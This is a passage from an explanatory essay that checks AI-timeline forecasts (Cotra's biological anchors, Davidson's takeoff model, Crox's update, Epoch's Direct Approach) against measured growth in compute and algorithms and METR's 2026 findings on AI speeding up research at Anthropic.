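|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion by 2025, then doubling every two years | About 3, then 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Price-performance | Doubling every 2.5 years | 1.3 | 1.35 to 1.6 |
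| Algorithmic progress | Doubling every 2 to 3 years | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | All of these together | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Her forecast of physical compute was remarkably good. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. On her assumptions it would buy four times as much in 2025, so a $1 billion run would get

$$10^{9} \times (4 \times 10^{17}) = 4 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}$$

Grok 4, the largest known run of 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

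She was much less accurate about training methods. She expected them to become about four times as efficient in those five years, but they improved threefold a year, which made them about 240 times as efficient. Measured by the compute that 2020 methods would have needed for the same result, Grok 4's training run was therefore about 75 times as large as she had forecast for the largest run of 2025.

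Alexander splits the measured 10.7 into factors of 3.6 for physical compute and 3.0 for algorithmic progress. (Cotra's figure is also 3.6, but this is a coincidence, since hers covers compute and methods together.) He also notes that Cotra left out the length of training runs, which has been growing.

Crox put the measured growth at about 12-fold a year. Both men assume threefold algorithmic progress, so they differ only on physical compute, which Crox estimated was growing four- to fivefold a year. Epoch's data are consistent with either figure. Multiplying its 2.6-fold annual growth in spending by its 1.35-fold annual improvement in hardware gives only 3.5-fold growth in compute, but Epoch also counted the compute used in finished training runs and found it growing 4.6-fold a year.

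The estimated growth rate also depends on the years chosen. Training Grok 4 took 1,600 times as much compute as training GPT-3, a factor of 4.4 per year over the five years between them. No larger run was publicly known by December 2026, and spreading the same increase over the six and a half years to that date gives a factor of 3.1 per year.

### What the faster growth does to the date

The time needed to close a gap in compute is

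$$\text{years} = \frac{\text{orders of magnitude to cross}}{\log_{10}(\text{yearly growth})}$$

Alexander puts the gap between the models of 2020 and Cotra's requirement at twelve orders of magnitude. At the expected and measured rates, that takes

$$\frac{12}{\log_{10} 3.6} \approx 22 \text{ years} \qquad \frac{12}{\log_{10} 10.7} \approx 12 \text{ years}$$

so the date moves from 2042 to 2032. Correcting the two kinds of growth separately shows how much each contributes:

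| Growth rates used | Yearly growth | Years | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6 | 22 | 2042 |
| Physical compute corrected | 4.7 | 18 | 2038 |
| Algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 | 13 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |
| Crox's figure | 12 | 11 | 2031 |

Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone brings the date forward by nine years, and correcting the estimate of physical compute as well adds only one more year. The disagreement between 10.7 and 12 hardly matters.

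This calculation is crude. It rounds the gap between GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP and Cotra's median of 3 × 10³⁴ up to twelve orders of magnitude. The actual gap is eleven, which would take 20 years to close at the slower rate and 11 at the faster one. The calculation also replaces her wide range of possible requirements with a single figure.

Cotra's assumptions imply that the compute used in the largest training run grows more than fivefold a year until 2025 and only about 2.5-fold a year afterwards. At those rates, the largest run reaches her median requirement in about 2044. Her full model, which also caps spending and algorithmic gains and allows for much higher requirements, gave 2052.

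Spending on the largest training run probably can't keep growing at the measured rate of 2.6-fold a year until 2032. Twelve years of such growth would multiply spending by about 95,000, from a few million dollars to several hundred billion. Crox slowed the growth in his own projections for this reason. If growth slows, 2032 is too early even if Cotra's compute requirement is exactly right.

### The study behind the slow rate

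Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They measured how much less compute newer methods needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the neural network that won a 2012 contest for recognising objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

Hernandez and Brown measured the FLOP needed to train six leading open-source networks from 2012 to 2019 to AlexNet's accuracy. EfficientNet-B0, from 2019, needed about 1/44 as much as AlexNet. Based on a curve fitted to all six networks, the required compute halved about every 16 months, which means methods became about 1.7 times as efficient each year.

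Cotra had some support for this figure from other fields. From 1996 to 2017, the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware halved about every 13 months. Grace studied six areas of computing in 2013, and Cotra's adviser Paul Christiano summarised her results as halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had found. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, she argued that large groups of researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark such as ImageNet, but couldn't measure their progress towards a transformative model because nobody had trained one. They would have to improve it indirectly, by improving image classifiers or language models. She added that such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and motor control before the total compute needed to train it fell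 by half.

These worries were sensible, but language models got around most of them. Predicting text gave researchers a benchmark they could work on directly, and models that got better at it also got better at programming, mathematics and much else. The same basic design, the transformer, also worked for images.

Cotra acknowledged that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and that she expected many readers to change her assumption. Using the 16-month figure without adjustment would have moved the date in the simple calculation from 2042 to 2038. Her adjustment therefore accounts for about four years of the error, and the study's low rate for about five more.

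Alexander thinks the study gave a low rate of progress because matching AlexNet was an easy task. Researchers had already found most of the ways to do it with less compute, while much more remained to discover about harder tasks. He says later research found that rates differed tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Cotra needed the rate for the most advanced models, where progress is faster.

### Later measurements of algorithmic progress

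Epoch AI has since made two estimates by collecting published results from many models, rather than retraining a few, and using statistics to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute and data. This approach covers far more models and levels of performance, but the estimates are less certain because the models weren't trained under the same conditions.

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* used about a hundred ImageNet models to measure how quickly algorithms improve. It estimated that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. That interval includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months, so the two studies don't clearly disagree.

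The threefold figure comes from Epoch's 2024 study of language models, which used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. The compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months means a 2.8-fold reduction each year, which people usually round to three.

The next table puts each rate into the simple calculation, with physical compute growing as Cotra expected.

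| Estimate | Halving time | Yearly gain | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2 to 3 years | 1.3 | 2042 |
| Hernandez and Brown | 16 months | 1.7 | 2038 |
| Epoch AI, images | 9 months (4 to 25) | 2.5 (1.4 to 8) | 2034 (2029 to 2040) |
| Epoch AI, language | 8 months (5 to 14) | 2.8 (1.8 to 5.3) | 2033 (2030 to 2037) |

Cotra's rate is below the whole interval for language models, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

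*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, compares Epoch's eight months with two similar ones, Dario Amodei's figure of about fourfold a year and a 2025 estimate by Gundlach and colleagues of about threefold. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei was guessing and Gundlach and colleagues worked from the falling prices of open models, which depend on the cost of running a model, not training it. Epoch's newsletter gives a much higher best guess of tenfold a year. Nobody now seems to defend a figure as low as 1.3.

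### Yudkowsky's objection to the anchors

Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's forecast for reasons that had little to do with growth rates. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he argues that the date of human-level AI depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available
- how much researchers know about building minds
- how much computing power it takes to build a mind with a given amount of knowledge

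A forecaster can extrapolate the first from a graph. The second is much harder to measure, and Yudkowsky thinks we know almost nothing about the third. If any one of the three is unknown, the forecast is unreliable.

Yudkowsky compares computation with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and home computers already drew that much in the 1980s. But nobody would use that figure to predict how much power human-level AI will need or when it will arrive, because we know that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. He argues that they also use computation in very different ways, and that comparing their computation only seems reasonable because we don't know how either would use it to produce intelligence.

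*Biological Anchors* quotes Karnofsky's answer that he would take an energy forecast seriously if energy behaved as computation does. AI improved steadily as it used more computation, and it was getting good at vision and speech just as the computation it used came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's, but neither pattern held for energy.

Since 2021, more training compute has continued to produce better models, which supports Karnofsky on the first condition. This shows that extra compute helps, but not how much is enough. Cotra relied on comparisons with the brain to estimate that amount, and such comparisons have held up badly in both directions. Training runs have used more computation than a human brain performs in a lifetime without producing human-level AI, while models with fewer parameters than a mouse has synapses can do work that takes a programmer hours.

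The anchors at least suggest a range for the compute requirement, so Yudkowsky goes too far in saying that they carry no information. Cotra's lowest figure, the unadjusted 10²⁴ FLOP of a human lifetime, and her highest, the 10⁴¹ FLOP of evolution, differ by 17 orders of magnitude. Compute takes about 31 years to grow by that much at 3.6-fold a year, but less than 17 at 10.7-fold. Faster growth therefore narrows the range of dates, and at the higher rate even a very poor estimate of the requirement can give a useful date.

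He did better at predicting the direction of the error. Researchers seldom forget a method that needs less compute, so an estimate that assumes the best method known today will probably turn out too high. He pointed to an estimate from about 2006 that was based on the amount of computation evolution had performed. He had thought it absurdly large at the time, although he hadn't known what would replace evolutionary search. Cotra did allow for better methods, but assumed far too little improvement.

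### Can old methods catch up with more compute?

Yudkowsky also tested Cotra's treatment of algorithmic progress against the past. If methods double in efficiency every two to three years, those of 2021 were about 50 times as efficient as those of 2006. A researcher using 2006 methods should then have been able to match any 2021 result with 50 times as much compute. By the same reasoning, 2006 methods should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute, which Yudkowsky thought plainly false.

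Mark Xu, replying on LessWrong, suggested that each method works well only over a certain range of compute. A newer method may need about ten times less compute within that range, but beyond it the old method hardly improves however much compute it gets. On this view, the main benefit of a new method is that researchers can keep getting better results by adding compute.

Chess fits this description. Christiano compared Fritz, which won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995, with a modern program. Modern software could have won that championship with about 50 times less compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000. Hardware therefore mattered more for reaching the 1995 standard, but software mattered far more for reaching the 2015 standard, because no realistic amount of hardware would have brought the old program up to it.

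Yudkowsky is therefore right that a single yearly factor can't describe progress over a long period. This is a problem for both Cotra's growth rate and her compute requirement, which is how much compute training would take with 2020 methods. If those methods plateau short of human-level AI, no amount of compute would be enough. But the problem is less serious over a few years, during which researchers have mostly refined one family of methods.

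He also mocked the date itself, citing a rule he credits to Charles Platt that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report said 2050. Barnett fitted a line to past forecasts, and it didn't match the rule very well, though it matched better when he left out predicted dates after 2100. The median forecast in that smaller set was 25 years away. The growth rates show which of Cotra's inputs was wrong, which the rule couldn't do even if it were reliable.

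### A complicated model with a few decisive inputs

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model was mainly an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's Law, meaning the long fall in the price of computation, would continue. Her model gave a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100 if the price stopped falling, 52% if it fell about another thousandfold, and 78% with the full fall she assumed.

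This is less damaging to Cotra's forecast than it sounds. Her probabilities are spread over about 20 orders of magnitude of possible compute requirements, so each extra order of magnitude of affordable compute should add about five percentage points to the probability of human-level AI, and it does. The end of Moore's Law also affects the probability by 2100 much more than the probability by 2035.

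Nostalgebraist added, almost as an aside, that the 34% still depended on Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress, which relied on one paper about image classifiers. This was a better criticism than his main one. He had found the input that later caused most of the error, but he offered it as a reason to trust the model less and didn't say the date was too late.

Cotra published a spreadsheet so that readers could try other inputs, but *Biological Anchors* shows why that wasn't enough to reveal the problem. Alexander changed the weights of the anchors and sped up algorithmic progress to a halving time of 1.5 years. At the same time, he lowered the spending limit from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, slowed economic growth and made the price of computation fall more slowly. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't do much. But the faster algorithmic progress made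 the date earlier, while most of the other changes made it later. He also never tried a rate of algorithmic progress close to threefold a year.

The spreadsheet used a single value for each growth rate. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety group Apollo Research argued in 2022 that this made the model overconfident, and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* similarly argues that moderate uncertainty about each fixed input would greatly widen the range of dates. Cotra's model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, which would have been noticeably higher if she had allowed for yearly algorithmic gains of anywhere from 1.3x to 3x.

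### One wrong input or a failed method?

Alexander concludes that the structure of Cotra's model held up. Progress since 2020 came largely from more compute, and researchers could express the gains from better methods as a multiple of compute. He thinks that correcting the model's estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have made the forecast "very close", and that correcting its estimate of physical compute as well would have made it look prescient.

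The growth rates give his argument some support, but he judges the corrected date by whether it agrees with what forecasters expect now. That agreement is weak evidence, because many forecasters extrapolate the same trends in compute and algorithms. A model with the right growth rates that overestimated the compute requirement a thousandfold would still predict a date about three years too late, and nobody can rule out such an error until human-level AI exists.

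He also overstates how much the growth rates contributed to one result. He writes that Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's later version of the model and got 2030. But Crox had also cut the compute requirement by a factor of 5,000. The faster growth alone moved the date only from 2040 to late 2034.

One critic who replied to Alexander in 2026 thought he had been far too generous. The critic compares Cotra's method with a Fermi estimate, which multiplies several rough guesses together. If each of five guesses is wrong by about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of about five. This works only when every guess is roughly right. When the forecaster doesn't understand one of the quantities, combining several estimates of it doesn't help.

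This is a fair criticism of Cotra's compute requirement, since her candidate estimates differ by much more than a factor of two. It applies less well to her supply forecast, because people can measure spending, prices and algorithmic efficiency, and two of her three guesses about them were good.

The critic also argued that the kind of change Yudkowsky expected has already happened. Reasoning models improve by using more compute on each answer (test-time compute), as well as in training. Each earlier generation of GPT had taken roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Outside estimates are that GPT-5 took only about 2.5 times as much as GPT-4. It was still much better, so training compute no longer rose in step with progress as Cotra's model assumed.

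Alexander sees reasoning models as a bend in the trend, not a new paradigm. He points out that the bend was in the length of task that AI could complete, which Cotra wasn't forecasting. A commenter on the critical reply defended her on grounds of cost, arguing that longer reasoning produced about two years of progress at almost no cost, but that pushing it much further soon makes an AI system more expensive than a person.

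Reasoning models partly fit Yudkowsky's prediction that the makers of human-level AI would use "an algorithmically different approach that eats computing power in a different way". They use more computing power to work out an answer, but developers still train them in much the same way as the language models of 2020, with reinforcement learning added. Yudkowsky seems to have had a more radical change in mind.

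In Epoch's language study, whose data ended in 2023, methods were already improving about threefold a year. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, so reasoning models also can't be the reason Cotra's growth rate was wrong. If they sped up progress further, that is another reason to expect an earlier date.

The year human-level AI arrives will be better evidence about the compute requirement than any of these arguments. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3's level, then in 2028 the largest training run would reach 5 × 10³¹ FLOP in 2020 terms, close to the median of Cotra's short-horizon anchor. At that rate, it would reach 6 × 10³⁴ in 2031, close to her medium-horizon anchor, and 8 × 10³⁸ in 2035, somewhat above her long-horizon one. An arrival in 2028 would mean her central requirement was hundreds of times too high.

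## Davidson's estimate of the compute to automate all cognitive work

In Cotra's model, AI never helps to improve AI. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy added that feedback in a 2023 report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He estimated that training AI to do all cognitive work would take about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 methods, and his model projected that AI would reach that point in 2043. Two years later, John Crox put newer data into the model, cut the requirement by a factor of 5,000 and moved the date to around 2030. By late 2026, AI did seem to be speeding up research at Anthropic, but the evidence from Google DeepMind was mixed.

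### What counts as a share of cognitive work

Davidson's target is AI that can do practically every cognitive task as well as a human professional, the most demanding of the four targets. The full version, *Takeoff speeds report*, counts part of a job as cognitive if someone could do it remotely or if the brain does it. Even a plumber's job includes cognitive tasks, such as looking at a leak and choosing how to fix it.

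Davidson weights each cognitive task by what people earned from it in 2020, so AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks if the tasks it can do earned people 20% of their pay for cognitive work that year. AI counts as able to do a task only if it can do it "readily", meaning that switching to AI would be profitable and an organisation could switch within a year if it tried. AI counts as automating a task only if there is also enough compute to run it in place of everyone who does the task. Neither definition requires anyone to have switched. Davidson acknowledged that there is no straightforward way to measure these shares.

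### A requirement borrowed from Cotra

Davidson took his range of possible requirements from Cotra's anchors. He assumed that doing all cognitive tasks takes ten times as much compute as transformative AI, which is what Cotra estimated. He also lowered the chance that it takes more compute than evolution did, from 10% to 4%. Ten times Cotra's median is 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP, close to his round figure of 10³⁶.

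His estimate is therefore not an independent check on hers, and any error in her model size or horizon length carries over to his. Some people thought his median requirement was too high, so he also ran the model with a median of about 10³¹ FLOP, which moved the median date from 2043 to 2033.

### From 20% of tasks to all of them

For his second estimate, Davidson guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, which puts the 20% level at 10³² FLOP. He thought the multiple could be anywhere from 10 to 100 million.

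| Evidence | Distance from 20% to 100% (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|
| AI trained with 10²⁷ FLOP probably couldn't do 20% of tasks | Less than 9 |
| Improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 | About 5 |
| Brain size and IQ | About 2 |
| Difficulty of automating only part of a job | Smaller than otherwise |
| Longer horizons for the hardest tasks | More than 5 |
| Davidson's overall guess | About 4 |

GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough to automate all cognitive work. Together they would multiply training compute by about 90,000. The horizon argument gives a similar figure, because a model that gets feedback once a month has a horizon about 260,000 times as long as one that gets it every ten seconds.

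The brain-size argument is the weakest. A 10% larger brain is associated with about five more IQ points, so a brain ten times as large, which takes about 24 such increases, would add about 120 points. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times the data, needs 100 times the compute. But nobody has a brain close to that size, and the argument depends on intelligence being a single scale. AI's abilities have turned out to be very uneven. Models do well at expert mathematics but fail at much ordinary office work, which suggests a larger compute gap than the IQ figures do.

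With the requirement fixed at 10³⁶, a larger distance makes the forecast date earlier, because AI reaches 20% with less compute and so starts to help with research sooner.

### One pass through the feedback loop

Like Cotra, Davidson calculates the effective compute of the largest training run from software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and spending. His model converts this into the share of tasks AI can do, then estimates how much that speeds up research. Faster research improves software and chips, and economic growth funds larger training runs, so the model repeats the calculation with the new values.

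If AI does a share *x* of research tasks, people can spend all their time on the rest, so research speeds up by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *x*). Computers can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did, which speeds up research further until the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck. Davidson's best guess for the maximum speed-up is 1/(1 − *x*)³. If AI does 20% of tasks, research therefore speeds up by a factor of between 1.25 and 1.95.

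The table shows a simplified calculation for the year after AI reaches 20%, using the middle value of 1/(1 − *x*)², or 1.56. Without AI's help, total past research grows by 25% a year for software and 5% for hardware. Each doubling of the software total gives 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, and each doubling of the hardware total gives five doublings of FLOP per dollar. Spending on the largest run doubles every three years.

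| Growth over one year | Without AI's help | With AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| Total software research | 1.25 times | 1.39 times |
| Software efficiency | 1.32 times | 1.51 times |
| Total hardware research | 1.05 times | 1.08 times |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.28 times | 1.46 times |
| Spending on the largest run | 1.26 times | 1.26 times |
| Effective compute | 2.1 times | 2.8 times |

The largest run therefore grows from 10³² to 2.8 × 10³² FLOP. If each order of magnitude adds 20 percentage points, AI can then do 29% of tasks, and in the next year it makes research about twice as fast. The full model includes delays and the difficulty of dividing research among more workers. In that model, going from 20% to 100% of tasks takes five years with AI's help and about 12 without it.

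The compute needed to run the AIs hardly limits this process. Astral Codex Ten quotes an example in which a lab trains human-level AI with 10³² FLOP over four months, which requires about 10²⁵ FLOP/s. With a tenth of that, the lab could run 100 million AI researchers at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s each. It is much less certain that they would have enough to do, because they would need chips for experiments and might spend most of their time waiting for results.

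### Why the original date varies

People quote Davidson's forecast as 2040, 2043 or 2044, partly because he ran the model in several ways.

| Version | AI could automate all cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Median of 10,000 runs with varied inputs | 2043 |
| One run with his best guess for every input | 2044 |
| The same run, if longer thinking can replace some training | About 2039 |

The last version probably explains why Crox and Scott Alexander both give "around 2040". Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the website where readers can change the inputs and get other dates. The uncertainty is much larger than these differences, since a tenth of the 10,000 runs reached full automation before 2030 and another tenth reached it in 2100 or later.

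Davidson repeated Cotra's biggest mistake about growth by assuming that software efficiency would improve too slowly. He knew that most measurements showed it doubling every one to two years, but he assumed 2.5 years to be cautious. He noted that a faster rate would move his forecast two to five years earlier. His model also assumed that investment would jump once people "woke up" to AI's potential, which he expected around 2034. In 2023, Alexander already thought this was too late, and by early 2025 companies had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

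Alexander was also suspicious of how closely 2043 matched prevailing opinion. Davidson's model adds a reason to expect human-level AI sooner, yet its date was later than Cotra's, which she had by then changed to 2040.

### How Crox inferred a lower requirement

Crox used faster growth rates, which moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. He then replaced the compute requirement taken from Cotra with one inferred from what AI could already do.

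Crox estimated that the best models of late 2024 had about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, he multiplied its training compute by the gain from better methods since 2022. For OpenAI's reasoning model o1, he guessed the size from its price. He judged that such models could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. On Davidson's curve, going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude more compute, two of them below 20%. Crox used this curve to estimate that full automation would take 2 × 10³² FLOP.

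This figure assumes 2022 methods, while Davidson's estimate of 10³⁶ assumes 2020 methods. If methods improved threefold a year, the figure would be about 2 × 10³³ with 2020 methods, so the true reduction from Davidson's estimate is closer to 500-fold than 5,000-fold.

The 2.5% is a judgement, not a measurement. Crox cited tests in which AI did about as well as skilled researchers who had four hours for the task. He also considered what the help was worth. Automating 1% of the work of a researcher paid $500,000 would be worth about $5,000 a year, and he thought researchers would pay at least that much. He considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible. If each doubling of the share below 20% takes the same multiple of compute, the requirement changes as follows:

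| Share of AI research tasks late-2024 AI could automate | Compute requirement with 2022 methods (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10³³ |
| 2.5% | 2 × 10³² |
| 10% | 3 × 10³¹ |

The requirement varies about 30-fold, but at Crox's growth rate of 12-fold a year, this range shifts the date by less than a year and a half. The assumed distance matters more. In his conservative scenario, AI starts at 1% and has eight orders of magnitude to go, which raises the requirement to 10³⁵ FLOP.

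The model gave 2032 with only the lower requirement, and late 2028 with the faster growth as well. Crox's headline date of 2030 is the mean of an aggressive scenario (2026), a central one (2027 to 2028) and a conservative one (2035).

### Share of code, share of tasks and speed of research

In Crox's central scenario, AI can automate at least 20% of AI research and development by the end of 2026. Nobody reports that share, so checking the scenario requires other measures.

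AI could write all of researchers' code and still speed up AI progress only slightly, as an invented example shows. Suppose researchers spend a quarter of their working time writing code, and AI takes over all of it. They then get through their work 1.33 times as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which new methods depend equally on labour and on compute for experiments. In that model, if the number of chips stays the same, the rate of discovery rises by a factor of only 1.15, the square root of 1.33. If half of all AI progress comes from larger training runs, which haven't sped up, overall progress is just 8% faster.

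Counting code can also exaggerate the benefit because AI makes code easy to produce. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic said this figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

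Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.

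Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI is strongest. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included.

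Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, argues that doubling the pace of progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. If training compute grows at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast. She squares that to allow for experiments, which gives four to nine times as much research labour. She then raises the figure to about ten because new ideas get harder to find as progress continues.

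Davidson's formula implies that AI would have to do between 54% and 90% of research tasks to multiply labour by ten. Cotra notes that her figure fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff of a 12-fold gain. Those reports are weak support, since METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

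### What Google DeepMind reported

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

This doesn't show that Google's AI could do less than 20% of research tasks. Under Davidson's formula and Cotra's simple model, an AI that could do 20% of them would speed up overall progress by only 6% to 20%, which would be hard to detect in a few months of data.

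In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. AI can be a major help with this work without making progress much faster. Google may also have sped up since October, but Kavukcuoglu gave no rate to compare with the report.

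### How the forecasts have done

Crox's forecast of 20% by the end of 2026 has probably come true at Anthropic. Even if progress there is only 1.3 times as fast and AI is the whole cause, the same reasoning implies that AI does at least a quarter of research tasks. The forecast looks doubtful only near the bottom of METR's range, where a speed-up of 1.1 could mean a share as low as 11%.

He underestimated how much AI would speed up research. He expected it to barely speed up overall progress in 2026 and 2027, with rapid acceleration only in 2028, when AI would be doing more than 80% of the work. Others were also too cautious; according to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Crox's aggressive scenario, in which every task was automated by the end of 2026, was too fast.

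Davidson's original settings put the 20% mark in 2036, about ten years later than Anthropic seems to have reached it in AI research. The comparison isn't exact, because his mark is for the whole economy and he expected research to be somewhat easier to automate. His growth rates were certainly too low, but it is less clear whether his compute figure was too high. Grok 4's effective compute was a thousandth of his 10³² FLOP figure for the 20% mark if methods improved threefold a year, and about half of it if they improved tenfold a year.

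If Davidson is right that four orders of magnitude separate 20% automation from full automation, and the leading models are now at the 20% mark, growth of 12-fold a year would bring full automation in about 2030, even if AI does not speed up that growth further.

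## Epoch's Direct Approach from scaling laws

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, set out in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023), estimates training compute without reference to the brain. Barnett and Besiroglu asked how well a language model must imitate human experts before it can do their work, then calculated the compute needed to train it using a formula fitted to much smaller models. The middle values of their assumptions give about 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP, close to Cotra's median of 3 × 10³⁴. A later correction to the formula lowers their estimate to about 3 × 10³² FLOP.

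### The premise

Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a model is at least as competent as a scientist if an expert can read many pages of its output without being able to tell whether a scientist wrote them, since any weakness would eventually show in the text. Turing's imitation game relies on the same idea, but here the judge is an expert who may use tools and take unlimited time.

Epoch scores a model by how much output a judge needs, on average, to reliably identify it as a model. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a chess program from another grandmaster, and nearly all games end sooner, the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster.

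Epoch AI chose scientific writing as the test for transformative AI. Its staff guessed how much text a model would have to write without being detected as a machine. The middle of their range was about 21,000 tokens, or nearly four papers at the typical length of about 5,600 tokens by Epoch's count.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

The next step uses pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. Each token's score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it as the next token. A probability of one half scores 0.69, and one tenth scores 2.3. The loss is the average score, in units called nats.

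Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to their losses:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

- *L* is the loss in nats per token.
- *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.
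- *A* and *α* set how much loss comes from the model's limited size, and how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
- *B* and *β* do the same for limited data.

Their fit had *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *α* = 0.339, *B* = 410.7 and *β* = 0.285. They tested their conclusions with a model called Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The formula gives it a loss of

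$$1.69 + 0.09 + 0.14 = 1.92$$

More compute can remove only the last two terms, which come to about 0.23 nats. The rest, *E*, remains because human writing is unpredictable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes *E* as the entropy of natural text, meaning the average surprise left for a reader who knows the true probability of every next word.

### From loss to evidence

Imagine an ideal judge who knows both the true probability *p* of each next token in human writing and the model's probability *q*. When the judge reads a token, the logarithm of the odds that a person wrote the text changes by ln(*p*/*q*). For human text, the average change is

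$$\text{average of } \ln\frac{p}{q} = (\text{average of } {-\ln q}) - (\text{average of } {-\ln p}) = L - E$$

The removable part of the loss is therefore also the evidence per token that a judge can use to tell the person from the model. As training reduces it, the judge has to read more text to tell them apart. This rate applies when the judge is reading human text. The rate for machine-written text can differ, though the two are usually close when the model imitates human writing well.

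Take a model with 0.01 nats of removable loss, and a judge who starts with even odds and wants odds of 9 to 1, or 90% confidence. That requires ln 9, or 2.2 nats of evidence:

$$\frac{\ln 9}{0.01} \approx 220 \text{ tokens}$$

Barnett and Besiroglu's formula gives a slightly lower average, 176 tokens. A judge who stops at 90% confidence is wrong 10% of the time, so the net evidence at the stopping point averages only 0.8 × ln 9.

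People miss most of these statistical clues. Barnett and Besiroglu account for this by dividing the evidence by a "human slowdown factor". With a factor of 10, the judge in the example needs about 2,200 tokens instead of 220, as if the judge noticed only one clue in ten.

Barnett and Besiroglu had not measured this factor. Estimates from Epoch's staff had a median of 53, a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th percentile of about 290. They proposed measuring it by showing volunteers a text one word at a time and asking them to stop when they were 90% sure who had written it.

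### From a length of text to FLOP

The calculation now runs backwards. For a model to last 21,000 tokens against a judge with a slowdown of 53, its removable loss must be

$$L - E = \frac{0.8 \times \ln 9 \times 53}{21{,}000} \approx 0.0044 \text{ nats}$$

which is about a fiftieth of Chinchilla's. Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, and the cheapest combination of size and data that reaches this loss is 4.3 × 10¹⁵ parameters and 2.3 × 10¹⁸ tokens:

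$$6 \times (4.3 \times 10^{15}) \times (2.3 \times 10^{18}) \approx 6 \times 10^{34} \text{ FLOP}$$

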